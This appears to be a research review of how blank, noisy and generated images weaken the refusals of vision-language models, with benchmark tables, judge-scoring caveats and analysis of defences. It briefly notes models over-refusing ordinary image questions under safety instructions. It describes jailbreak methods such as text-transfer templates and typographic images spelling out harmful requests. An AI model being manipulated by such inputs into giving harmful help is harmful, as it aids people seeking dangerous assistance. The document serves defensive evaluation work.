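# How well jailbreak defences hold up on noisy, generated and blank images

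## Vision-language models, jailbreaks and unusual images

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. For example, a user can upload a chart and ask what it shows. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as for help building a weapon, and they do so fairly reliably when the request is only text. Many models refuse less reliably when an image accompanies the request. Even an unrelated photograph, a blank canvas or random static can have this effect.

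Researchers have built many defences against jailbreaks of vision-language models. A defence that works on photographs may fail on noise, blank images or generated images. Attackers can choose which image to send, so it matters whether protection measured on photographs carries over to these other kinds.

### From picture to answer

The standard design is easiest to follow in LLaVA, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a beach and types "What should I pack?" The photograph goes first to a vision encoder, a neural network that turns pixels into vectors, lists of numbers that describe what is in each part of the picture. LLaVA borrows its encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. A language model cannot use these vectors as they are, so a projector converts them.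 In LLaVA the projector is a single matrix of learned weights. If X is the image, g the encoder and W the matrix, the output is

H = W · g(X)

and each vector in H has the same length as the vectors that stand for words inside the language model. These converted vectors are the visual tokens. They join the tokens of the typed question in one sequence, and the sequence goes to the language backbone, the text model at the core of the system (Vicuna, in LLaVA's case). The backbone writes the answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the image, the question and the answer so far. *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a survey, still gives this layout as the standard one.

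*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Google's Gemma 3 processes images. The encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. The model then averages neighbouring patches to reduce the grid to 16 by 16, so the backbone receives 256 visual tokens per image.

The number of visual tokens doesn't depend on what the picture shows. A blank canvas and a street scene each produce 256, while a request without a picture produces none. Attaching a blank picture therefore differs from attaching none, though most people would treat the two alike.

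A text prompt can only use tokens from a fixed vocabulary, while an image's pixel values range over an enormous, nearly continuous space. In *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*, Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025) regard that space as a weakness because it gives attackers many more options that a defence has to cover.

### What the training covers

In the older recipe, developers first train the backbone on text and also use text to teach it to refuse. They or another team then attach a vision encoder and train the combination on images. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) calls this order late fusion.

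LLaVA's image training had two stages. Its developers first froze the encoder and the backbone and trained only the projector, on 595,000 captioned images from a web collection. They then trained the projector and the backbone together on 158,000 samples of questions, descriptions and reasoning about COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Its successor, LLaVA-1.5, is often the test model in defence research. It has a two-layer network as its projector and a larger second-stage mixture of 665,000 samples. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists the mixture's ten parts. One has 40,000 samples of conversation without images, and another has 80,000 samples of questions about the text on book covers. The other eight, about 544,000 samples, are based on photographs. None of the ten is a safety dataset. LLaVA-1.5 was thus trained extensively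 to answer questions about photographs, but hardly at all to refuse harmful requests accompanied by a photograph, let alone by static.

One possible consequence is what Ye and colleagues describe as catastrophic forgetting, in which further training without safety examples weakens the refusals that the backbone learned earlier. Forgetting cannot fully explain the unsafe answers of LLaVA-1.5. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) gave the 7-billion-parameter version 1,110 malicious requests. The model answered unsafely 1.91% of the time when the requests were plain text, and 61.53% of the time when they came with the harmless photographs that the dataset pairs with them. The weights were identical in both runs, so most of the ability to refuse had survived the image training, and the presence of an image kept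 it from taking effect. The suspected cause is representation shift, a change in the model's internal activations when an image is added to the text.

Image training data has since become more varied. LLaVA-NeXT added documents and charts, according to *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025), and *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) describes 22 million samples in seven categories that include tables, code and science. Images are also introduced earlier in training. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports a shift towards early fusion, in which the model trains on text and images together from the start, and *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) lists Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash among recent models that use images during base training. The description of a text-trained backbone with photographs added afterwards best fits the open models of 2023 and 2024. Most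 defence experiments used those models, which is a reason to check the date of each result.

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) found that all the models it covers did well on standard safety tests but substantially worse on adversarial ones, both with and without images. Developers also test safety with images themselves. The system card for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* describes evaluations on disallowed combinations of text and image, and Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* has a separate row for image-to-text safety. But a single aggregate row doesn't show whether a model is equally safe with every kind of image or is safe with photographs and weak on other images.

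### Jailbreaks and how researchers score them

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give harmful help that it would otherwise refuse. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test inputs that get a harmful answer, so a lower ASR is safer. The literature uses the word "attack" even when the image is blank.

Researchers often have thousands of answers to check for harm, so they nearly always use another model as the judge, and judges work by different rules. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with a published scoring rubric called StrongREJECT. A refusal scores zero. The judge rates any other answer on how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5, and the average is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 or above counts as a successful jailbreak, so two ratings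 of 3 are just enough. Liu, Shang and colleagues used a coarser rule. A Llama-3.1-8B judge decided whether the answer was safe, and they treated "safe" as equivalent to a refusal. A vague and useless answer could easily count against the model under this rule but not under the rubric.

The choice of judge can substantially change the measured attack success rate (ASR). In an audit by Chen and colleagues, the rubric judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time, and its ASR differed from that of a judge built on a non-OpenAI model by up to 18 percentage points. They advise caution with any difference near 10 points. A five-point gap between two defences is therefore weak evidence that one is better when the figures come from different papers using different judges.

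A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so researchers also report utility, meaning how well the defended model still does ordinary tasks. A common measure is MM-Vet, a benchmark of open-ended questions about images. LLaVA-1.5 with the 7-billion-parameter backbone scored 31.1 on it, against 25.5 for the original LLaVA of the same size, so a defence that lowered the score by six points would erase the improvement between the two generations. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, observed that models under a safety instruction often decline questions about an image that they answer correctly without the instruction. For defences that block inputs outright, the corresponding measure is the false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that they block.

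### Four types of image

In machine learning, distribution shift means that the data a system receives in use differ from the data it was trained on. Most of the evidence on visual distribution shift, where the data are images, concerns four types.

- A **natural photograph** comes from a camera: a dog on a lawn.
- A **blank image** has one colour throughout, such as a plain white square.
- **Random noise** consists of pixel values that chance has set or disturbed, like the static on an untuned television.
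- A **generated image** comes from a text-to-image diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion, which starts from noise and removes it step by step under the guidance of a written prompt. "A lighthouse in the snow" would do as a prompt.

These image types can overlap. Liu, Shang and colleagues made their noisy images by adding Gaussian noise to existing photographs, and how much of the photograph remains depends on the strength of the noise. A generated image may look like a snapshot or an oil painting, so its origin doesn't determine its appearance. Typographic images differ from the others because their content is written words, which can contain the request itself.

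Random noise is easy to confuse with an optimised perturbation because both can look like grain. To make an optimised perturbation, an attacker computes pixel changes that push a model towards a chosen output, usually with access to the model's internal workings. Random noise has no target output, and the same noise can be used on any model. Blurring a picture may break a computed pattern, but a blank image has no pattern to break, so a defence's success against optimised perturbations is weak evidence that it will work against random noise or blank images.

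### Where a defence can act

Ye and colleagues sort defences by whether they work during training or while the model runs. For comparing results across image types, it is more useful to sort them by the part of the pipeline they act on and the images their designers used to tune them.

| Where it acts | What the defence does | How particular images enter |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Further training teaches the VLM to refuse harmful requests that come with pictures | Through the pictures in the training set |
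| The image | Software cleans the picture or replaces it, for instance with a caption | Through what the cleaning or captioning model learned to expect |
| The activations | A correction shifts the internal vectors while the VLM processes the input | Through the reference images behind the correction |
| The prompt or the decoding | Extra text asks for safe behaviour, or a safety score changes which token comes next | Through the examples that shaped the text or the score |
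| A separate detector | Another program inspects the input and blocks it if it looks dangerous | Through the examples that set the threshold |

CIDER, one of the methods in the survey by Ye and colleagues, shows how the last column can matter. It removes noise from an image step by step and measures how far the image's meaning is from the request's before and after. If the distance changes by more than a threshold, CIDER rejects the input. A threshold that suits photographs with computed perturbations might reject a harmless grainy image, or let a blank one through because removing noise hardly changes it. AdaShield only puts a safety text in front of the request, so it is less obvious how the image type would affect it. These expectations are based on the methods' designs, and experiments may overturn them.

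The choice of defence also depends on access to the model. Retraining a model or correcting its activations requires control of its internals, which usually means being its developer. Customers of a hosted model can still use safety prompts and many detectors, which don't require that control.

### Three variables that studies often change together

If a model complies with harmful requests more often when they come with generated images than with noise, the cause may be the image type, the image's relevance to the request, or the accompanying text. Researchers usually generate an image to fit the request, while noise is unrelated to any request. The text may also differ, from a bare harmful question to a long jailbreak written for text-only models, which may work whatever image accompanies it. All three variables matter when interpreting benchmarks such as JailBreakV-28K, which reports that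 image type affects attack success.

Chen and colleagues show that a simple comparison of image types can mislead. They kept the harmful instruction identical and used composite pictures of twelve tiles, three carrying parts of the request and nine serving as filler. With one answer per request, ASR on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B was 19% with noise as filler, 24% with unrelated photographs and 29% with generated scenes that matched the request. With three answers per request, photographs and noise came out level, and the generated scenes led by about 9 points. The researchers then shuffled the generated scenes so that each request got a scene made for another request. ASR fell by about 12 points, although the origin of the tiles, their number and two measures of visual detail stayed the same. Relatedness to the request could therefore account for the generated scenes' entire lead on this model.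 The other four models in the main comparison showed no significant effect, so it would be rash to generalise.

*Reading Scene States* (2026) keeps the scene and the question fixed and redraws the picture in several art styles, so the main thing that changes is the look of the image.

In the same experiments, Chen and colleagues tested whether simply adding an image affected how often OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o gave harmful answers. It did so for 1.3% of requests without an image, 0.0% with a harmless, unrelated image, and 28.4% with a composite from a published attack, which shows parts of the request inside the image. Adding harmless photographs had raised LLaVA-1.5's rate from about 2% to over 60%. The two sets of figures aren't exactly comparable because the requests and judges differed, but GPT-4o's harmful answers evidently depended on what the image showed, while almost any image was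 enough to raise LLaVA-1.5's rate.

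## How benchmarks vary the image behind a harmful request

JailBreakV-28K is a benchmark of 28,000 text-image pairs that later defence papers use to report results by image type. In *JailBreakV*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether jailbreaks written for text-only models also work on VLMs. They paired every jailbreak text with four different images, so their results can also be used to compare photographs, noise, blank images and generated images.

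### How Luo and colleagues built JailBreakV-28K

The researchers began with 2,000 harmful requests in 16 categories, such as malware and fraud. They used known text jailbreaks to turn these requests into 89,940 jailbreak texts, then ran each text on eight text-only models, including Llama 2, Vicuna and Phi-2. They used Llama Guard, a classifier, to label each answer as harmful or harmless. They then ranked the texts by how many of the eight models gave a harmful answer and kept the top 5,000, about one in eighteen.

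These texts belong to three families. Template texts add text around the unchanged request, persuasion texts rephrase the request to argue for answering it, and logic texts express it indirectly. The percentages in the paper are consistent with about 4,584 template texts, 342 persuasion texts and 74 logic texts, so any overall figure depends mostly on the template family.

Each text appears in four versions, with a blank image, random noise, an ImageNet photograph or an image generated by Stable Diffusion (SD), for a total of 20,000 cases. In these text-transfer attacks, the jailbreak is in the text and the image is an attachment. Because the text is the same in all four versions, any difference in attack success rate (ASR) must come from the image.

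A difference in results between SD images and photographs need not come from the type of picture, though. The researchers generated the SD images from keywords in the jailbreak text, and the dataset card for *JailBreakV 28K* lists an SD file with "SD_related" in its name. They chose the photographs at random. An SD image therefore differs from a photograph both in how it was made and in how closely it relates to the request. The benchmark has no related photographs or unrelated SD images, so its results can't separate the effects of these two differences.

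The benchmark from Luo and colleagues never gives a VLM the text without an image. They did test the 5,000 texts on the text-only language models that VLMs are built on, and those models answered harmfully 68.7% of the time on average. But training on images usually changes a language model's weights, so the gap between that figure and a VLM's rate does not measure the effect of attaching an image.

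The other 8,000 cases use image-based attacks from earlier work, in which the picture itself contains harmful content.

### Results by image type

The table gives the ASR in per cent for the 20,000 text-transfer cases on ten open models. The models all date from early 2024 or earlier, and none has an added defence.

| Model | Photograph | Noise | Blank | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 60.3 | 62.1 | 59.9 | 63.2 |
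| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 64.9 | 64.8 | 66.1 | 66.4 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 26.7 | 32.0 | 27.3 | 30.3 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 51.6 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 57.1 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 36.8 | 39.5 | 45.6 | 43.0 |
| LLaMA-Adapter-v2 | 66.9 | 68.9 | 68.0 | 68.5 |
| OmniLMM-12B | 73.1 | 75.2 | 76.6 | 76.2 |
| InfiMM-Zephyr-7B | 67.8 | 71.2 | 72.2 | 72.0 |
| InternLM-XComposer2-VL-7B | 48.0 | 51.2 | 52.2 | 50.6 |
| Bunny-v1 | 46.5 | 46.2 | 49.1 | 48.5 |
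| **Mean** | **54.3** | **56.8** | **57.3** | **57.6** |

Photographs were slightly safer than the other types. They had the lowest rate on seven of the ten models, and SD images had a higher rate than photographs on all ten. But the gap between the means is only 3.3 points, and no type was the most dangerous on every model. Blank images, which are unrelated to the request, averaged within 0.3 points of SD images. Relatedness can hardly explain why photographs were safer, since noise and blank images are just as unrelated.

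Luo and colleagues summarise the spread across the four image types with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. LLaVA-1.5-7B has a mean of 61.4% and a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so its coefficient is about 2%. Qwen-VL-Chat has a mean of 41.2% and a standard deviation of 3.3 points, so its coefficient is about 8%. The average coefficient for all ten models in the table is 3.4%.

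The paper reports an average coefficient of 9.0 and calls it small. This is the mean of thirty values, one for each combination of model and text family, so the 74 logic texts count as much as the thousands of template texts.

The paper's average ASR of 50.5% for the text-transfer attacks also does not match its data, since the forty cells above average 56.5%. The paper's 44% average for the whole benchmark is consistent with 56.5%, so 50.5% is probably a mistake.

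The text affected attack success far more than the picture did. SD images had a mean ASR of 57.6% when paired with a jailbreak text, but only about 6.5% in the image-based part of the benchmark, where they appear with an ordinary question that refers to the picture.

### Why strong texts can hide an effect of the image

Luo and colleagues conclude from these results that text jailbreaks work regardless of the image, but the way they selected the texts limits this conclusion. A text that has already broken most of eight models will often succeed with any image attached, so its four versions give the same result. By keeping only the top 5,000 of 89,940 texts, the researchers removed many of the borderline cases, where the model might have either complied or refused and an image could have changed the outcome.

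The benchmark's own breakdown by family supports this. Persuasion texts were much less successful on the ten models than template texts, and the image mattered more with them:

| Family | Photograph | Noise | Blank | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 56.1 | 58.5 | 58.9 | 59.1 |
| Persuasion | 29.2 | 34.4 | 36.3 | 36.6 |

The gap between photographs and SD images is 3.0 points for template texts and 7.4 for persuasion texts. Some models show much wider gaps between image types. InstructBLIP-7B answered 32.7% of the persuasion texts harmfully with a photograph and 53.5% with noise. With 342 texts, chance could produce a difference of a few points but is unlikely to produce one of 21 points. Across all texts, that model's gap is only about five points, because persuasion texts make up only about 7% of the total.

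This does not prove that selection hid the effect. The families differ in wording as well as strength, and most of the ten models were far from a 100% success rate, so an image could have raised the rate even with template texts. A direct test would run the 84,940 discarded texts, or the bare requests, with the same four images. Until then, the small differences in JailBreakV-28K are good evidence about strong jailbreak texts but weak evidence about plain harmful requests.

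### The same model under a different judge

*Immune* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence that steers the model's choice of words. Its supplement includes a second set of results on the benchmark for Qwen-VL, an open model from 2023, without the defence. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge, while Luo and colleagues used Llama Guard. The two sets of results with template texts are as follows.

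| Judge | Photograph | Noise | Blank | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 39.6 | 42.6 | 49.0 | 46.3 |
| GPT-4 | 53.3 | 46.1 | 53.1 | 52.2 |

Under Llama Guard, photographs had the lowest rate, more than nine points below blank images. Under GPT-4, photographs had the highest rate by a fraction of a point, and noise had the lowest. The rate for photographs was almost 14 points higher under GPT-4 than under Llama Guard, while the rates for the other image types were three to six points higher.

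The two models are very probably the same version of Qwen-VL, although the evidence is indirect. Luo and colleagues tested Qwen-VL-Chat, the version trained for conversation, while the supplement says only "Qwen-VL". However, the supplement also compares the defence with a safety-trained model from *VLFeedback* (2024) and says the two share a base model. The base model in *VLFeedback* is Qwen-VL-Chat with 7 billion parameters.

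The judge may not be the only difference, since two teams can use different settings for generating answers, and a model that samples its words at random varies its answers between runs. Still, the order of image types on this model changes from one evaluation to the next, so a claim that Qwen-VL is weakest on blank images, or on photographs, depends on which evaluation is used. When a paper reports that a defence lowers the ASR on noise, the right baseline is the undefended rate from the same paper.

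Averages also need to be compared with care. Ghosal and colleagues report an average of 22.99% for the undefended model, far below the 41.2% that follows from the results of Luo and colleagues, even though GPT-4 scored the template texts as *more* successful. The difference probably comes from weighting. A plain mean of the supplement's twelve combinations of image type and text family is about 22%, but it gives two thirds of the weight to persuasion and logic texts, which rarely succeed and make up only about 8% of the benchmark.

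### MM-SafetyBench and requests split between text and image

An older benchmark tests what happens without a jailbreak text. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *MM-SafetyBench*, wrote 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios with the help of GPT-4 and made three images for each, 5,040 pairs in all. A harmless question shows the method. Suppose the original is "List the steps for baking a baguette." The key phrase is "baguette", and the three images are:

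- an SD image, generated from the prompt "A photo of" followed by the key phrase
- a typographic image, with the phrase in black letters on a white background
- a combined image, with the SD image on top and the typographic image below it

The researchers then reword the question to remove the phrase. The new version states that the image shows a product and asks for the steps to make it. The model has to take the missing word from the picture, so the image must be relevant, unlike in the text-transfer cases. With a blank image, the question would have no subject. The prompt "A photo of" also pushes the SD images towards a photographic look, so they provide little evidence about images in other styles.

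On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average ASR was 41.0% for the original questions without an image, 45.4% with SD images, 71.5% with typographic images and 72.1% with combined ones. Five scenarios on politics or legal, financial and health advice inflate these averages, because the scoring rules count an answer as unsafe if it expresses a political opinion or lacks a professional disclaimer. The model failed on 79% to 95% of those questions even without an image. In the eight scenarios about plainly harmful content, the averages were 11% without an image, 16% with SD images, 55% with typographic images and 56% with combined ones.

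Written words in the image were much more dangerous than a generated picture of the same thing. One explanation is that the model's safety training did not cover requests written in images. Another is that SD images often failed to convey the phrase. A picture of bread might suggest "loaf" rather than "baguette", and many kinds of fraud have no obvious picture. The image versions also reword the question, so comparing them with the text-only baseline does not isolate the effect of the image.

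A model can appear safe because it failed to understand a request. Liu, Zhu and colleagues therefore also measured how often models refused, and found that IDEFICS had a low attack success rate (ASR) because it gave irrelevant answers. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports a similar problem with DeepSeek-VL2. Typographic attacks on that model had an ASR about 20 points higher than attacks with meaningful pictures, but its answers were often strings of repeated words or symbols. A low ASR with one image type may only mean that the model could not understand images of that type.

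The advantage of typographic images also depends on the test. Luo and colleagues reused the three image methods from MM-SafetyBench on the same model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, but with their own requests and with Llama Guard as the judge. They measured 6.8% for SD images, 6.5% for typographic images and 20.1% for combined images, so the large gap between SD and typographic images in MM-SafetyBench did not appear in their test.

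Before building the benchmark, Liu, Zhu and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that bears more directly on whether the picture's relevance to the question matters. They put 300 harmful questions to LLaVA-1.5, each once with a relevant picture from Google's image search and once with a random picture from LLaVA's training data. The attack success rate with the random pictures was about 5.1% for illegal activity and 2.3% for hate speech, and it was much higher with the relevant ones. The experiment didn't use an image generator for either set, so the result suggests that relevance made the difference, rather than whether the pictures were generated.

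Those low rates are hard to reconcile with the far higher one that Liu, Shang and colleagues measured with harmless photographs. The requests and judges differed, and pictures from LLaVA's own training data may have been unusually familiar to the model. An unrelated photograph evidently weakens LLaVA-1.5's refusals a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the dataset.

### Newer test suites

*OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) is a large benchmark, with 13 attacks and 15 defences, but it does not isolate the effect of image type. It uses one diffusion model, PixArt-XL, to make all its base images, and it reports results by attack. On GPT-5, the typographic attack FigStep succeeded 4.2% of the time, and MML, which disguises the request, succeeded 15.3% of the time. Because these attacks change the picture and the wording together, the results cannot show how GPT-5 would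 respond if a blank image or a photograph replaced the picture and the text stayed the same.

*MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varies the image separately. Its main benchmark combines 272 harmful requests with six ways of phrasing them and five kinds of generated image related to the task. For comparison, it adds four controls: a photograph, noise, a blank image and no image. GPT-5 scores the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 4 or 5 counts as a success.

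| Image | ASR (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 34.8 |
| Photograph | 35.5 |
| Noise | 35.5 |
| Blank | 37.0 |
| Generated, shows a danger related to the request | 43.2 |
| Generated, shows a professional role | 43.6 |
| Generated, shows a work scenario | 44.9 |
| Generated, shows an identity credential | 45.2 |
| Generated, shows an authorisation document | 47.7 |

The paper covers 16 models, but the figures for the generated images equal the averages of just four: Gemma 3 12B, Step3-VL-10B, Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison is therefore evidence about those four models.

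On these models, released in 2025 and 2026, adding a photograph, noise or a blank image changed the attack success rate (ASR) by at most 2.2 points. The phrasings are themselves mild jailbreaks, so they could be hiding an effect, as the strong texts in JailBreakV-28K may have done. However, generated images still raised the ASR by 8 to 13 points under the same phrasings.

The content of those images probably raised the ASR. An authorisation document, which suggests that the user has permission, had a larger effect than a picture of the danger itself. But all the related images in the comparison are generated and none of the controls are, so the design has the same gap as JailBreakV-28K. Adding a photograph of a real identity card and a generated picture of an unrelated street would fill this gap. The averages also hide differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a relatively high ASR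 without any image, the reverse of the general pattern.

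## Why blank and noisy images can weaken refusals

JailBreakV-28K has no text-only condition, so it cannot show the effect of attaching an image. Liu, Shang and colleagues included one in the experiment where harmless photographs made LLaVA-1.5 give unsafe answers much more often. They also tested a blank image, a noisy one and a written caption. These comparisons help show what about an image causes the increase.

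### One request in five versions

The researchers gave each model the same harmful requests in five forms: with the original photograph, with Gaussian noise added to it, with a blank image instead, with a caption instead, and as text alone. The larger set of requests, VLSafe, contains malicious requests that a model can answer without looking at the picture. The other, JailbreakLLMs, supplied 330 jailbreak prompts, which the researchers paired with COCO photographs. The three models, two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and the similar ShareGPT4V, all use Vicuna as their language backbone. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers.

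| Requests | Model | Photograph | Blank | Noise | Caption | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSafe | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.5 | 56.9 | 57.2 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| VLSafe | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 31.8 | 38.5 | 32.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| VLSafe | ShareGPT4V | 57.1 | 52.4 | 55.3 | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| JailbreakLLMs | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21.5 | 23.9 | 25.8 | 4.9 | 12.7 |
| JailbreakLLMs | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 12.4 | 16.3 | 14.8 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
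| JailbreakLLMs | ShareGPT4V | 19.3 | 23.9 | 24.2 | 8.3 | 10.2 |

On VLSafe, a blank image weakened LLaVA-1.5-7B's refusals almost as much as a photograph did, so most of the effect cannot depend on what the picture shows. The caption results support this, since the unsafe rate stayed at 5.5% even though a caption gives the model much of the photograph's content in words. However, the extra length of an image input could have weakened the refusals by itself, because LLaVA-1.5 turns an image into more than 570 tokens, while a caption is short.

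The larger LLaVA model was safer in every condition, but adding an image still raised its unsafe rate on VLSafe from under 1% to more than 30%. It was most often unsafe with the blank image, while the 7B model was most often unsafe with the photograph, so neither image type is consistently worse.

The effect was smaller on JailbreakLLMs. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, adding an image raised the success rate by 9 to 13 percentage points over text alone. Oddly, with an image attached, these jailbreak prompts succeeded much less often than the plain requests in VLSafe. With only 330 prompts, the differences of a few points between photographs, blanks and noise could be due to chance.

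A smaller test of LLaVA-1.5-7B found the same pattern. *VLM-GUARD* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sent the model 100 harmful instructions and used Llama Guard as the judge. ASR was 15% for text alone and 34% with a blank image. When jailbreak prompts were wrapped around harmful instructions, ASR was 42% for text alone and 46% with a blank image, a gap that chance could easily produce with 100 inputs. This fits the suspicion about JailBreakV-28K that an image adds little when the jailbreak text is already strong.

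### The representation-shift account

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, its hidden state. The last input token's hidden state matters most for refusals, because the model uses it to choose the first word of its answer, and that word often determines whether the model refuses.

Liu, Shang and colleagues start from the fact that developers usually train the vision encoder and the language backbone separately. The vectors from the two parts then tend to occupy different regions of the model's internal space. Attaching an image moves the hidden states away from the region where the backbone learned to refuse, and its refusals weaken. The researchers express this as

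h(x, img) = h\*(x, img) + α[h(x, img′) − h(x)]

Here x is the request, img is the attached image and img′ is an image without content. The left side is the hidden state the model actually produces. The ideal state h\* would include the useful information from img without any harmful displacement. The bracket is the difference between the state with img′ and the state with text alone, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference affects the result.

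The equation assumes that photographs cause the same displacement as a blank image and add their own information on top. If so, subtracting the displacement should restore refusals, which is the idea behind CMRM, the proposed defence. This assumption can't be tested with a blank image, because an ideal model would treat a request with a blank image like the request alone. h\* would then equal h(x), and the equation would hold for any displacement if α is 1.

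As part of their evidence for this account, they recorded the last token's hidden state at the top layer for all five versions of the requests. They then plotted these states in two dimensions using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The two text-only versions lie apart from the three versions with images for all three models, most clearly on VLSafe.

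Such a plot shows that the model represents the two kinds of input differently, but not that the difference weakens refusals. Inputs with hundreds of visual tokens probably differ in many ways from inputs with none, and PCA picks out the largest differences whether or not they affect safety. English and French requests might well form separate clusters too, without either group being less safe.

*VLM-GUARD* has a similar plot for LLaVA-1.5-7B, in which harmful and harmless requests are largely separate without an image but overlap more with a blank one. Liu, Wang and colleagues infer that the image blurs the model's distinction between the two kinds of request. But requests that overlap in the plot's two dimensions may still be far apart in one of the thousands of dimensions it leaves out.

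### Removing the shift to test for a cause

Changing the hidden states and seeing how refusals change is a better test of cause. Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) did this with five models in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*. They averaged the displacement that harmless images cause to get a single direction, then subtracted that direction at one layer while the model processed requests with jailbreak images.

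The researchers tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on 63 requests that it always refused as text. It refused 15.9% of them with the image, and 61.9% after the researchers subtracted the image direction. Subtracting a random direction of the same size left the rate at 15.9%, so the recovery did not come from just disturbing the model. They repeated the test at three layers in each model, and the image direction clearly outperformed the random one in 13 of the 15 cases.

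The direction of the displacement was also similar for harmless and jailbreak images. At the layer tested in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the two average directions had a cosine similarity of 0.95, where 1 means identical. This supports the idea that much of the displacement comes from the presence of an image rather than its content, but the evidence is indirect for blank images because the test did not include any.

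The size of the recovery depends heavily on how refusals are counted. Yin and colleagues looked for typical refusal phrases at the start of the answer. When a language model judged the answers instead, it counted far more of the original answers as refusals, and the average gain across the 15 cases fell from 41 points to 8. The image direction still outperformed the random one in 13 cases. So the shift is probably one cause of weaker refusals in these models, but it is uncertain how much of the weakening it explains.

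### What random noise adds

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, tested whether noise makes an ordinary image more dangerous. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, which leaves the picture recognisable. For the text, they used 1,200 difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that can lead a model to produce toxic language. An automatic classifier scored each output for properties such as profanity and threats, and any score above 0.5 counted as a successful attack.

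| Model | Clean image | Noisy image |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 50.5 | 57.2 |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 34.8 | 44.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.7 | 60.1 |

The attack success rate rose on all three models, although the 2.4-point rise on LLaVA-1.5 is close to what chance could produce. Much of the increase was in milder categories. On MiniGPT-4, the share of outputs with profanity rose from 25.1% to 31.2%, while severe toxicity rose only from 1.5% to 2.3%. Noise also lowered all three models' scores on MM-Vet by 1.7 to 5.5 points, so it evidently disrupts how they process images in general, not just their safety.

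The appendix covers four somewhat newer models and three strengths of noise. Its standard deviations are on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, so a value of 30 means slightly stronger noise than the 0.1 in the main test.

| Model | Clean | Noise 30 | Noise 50 | Noise 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 45.4 | 46.4 | 47.6 | 48.5 |
| Ivy-VL-3B | 29.9 | 35.5 | 40.3 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.8 | 39.3 | 39.5 | 46.1 |
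| InternVL2.5-8B | 43.9 | 51.5 | 52.8 | 54.0 |

ASR tended to rise with the strength of the noise on every model, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the overall pattern. At the strongest setting, the increase ranged from 3 points on Llama-3.2-Vision to 12 on Ivy-VL. On MiniGPT-4, however, ASR peaked at 46.3% with a noise standard deviation of 50 and fell to 44.1% at 75.

Wang and colleagues offer a conjecture about the cause. If I is the clean image, T the text and η the noise, they approximate the model's output f as

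f(I + η, T) ≈ f(I, T) + ∇f · η

where ∇f describes how the output responds to small changes in the pixels. Because most training images are clean, noise may push the input into regions that training covered poorly, where the safety behaviour is less reliable.

The unfamiliarity part of this argument is plausible, but the mathematics does not show that noise should make a model less safe. The noise averages to zero, so the last term does too, and a random push is as likely to lead away from harmful text as towards it. The researchers also give an inequality in which noise increases the loss and treat the increase as a greater risk, but they define the loss as the distance between the model's output and a harmful target text, so a larger loss would mean a safer output. The case that noise is harmful therefore rests on the measurements.

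Those measurements seem to conflict with the VLSafe results, where noise lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate from 61.5% to 57.2%, but the two tests measure different behaviour. VLSafe requests ask for harmful help, and a judge decides whether the model gave it. RealToxicityPrompts gives the model the start of a text, and a classifier checks the continuation for offensive words. A sentence full of swearing might fail the RealToxicityPrompts test but pass the VLSafe one. Noise could easily make a model's language cruder without making it more willing to help with a crime.

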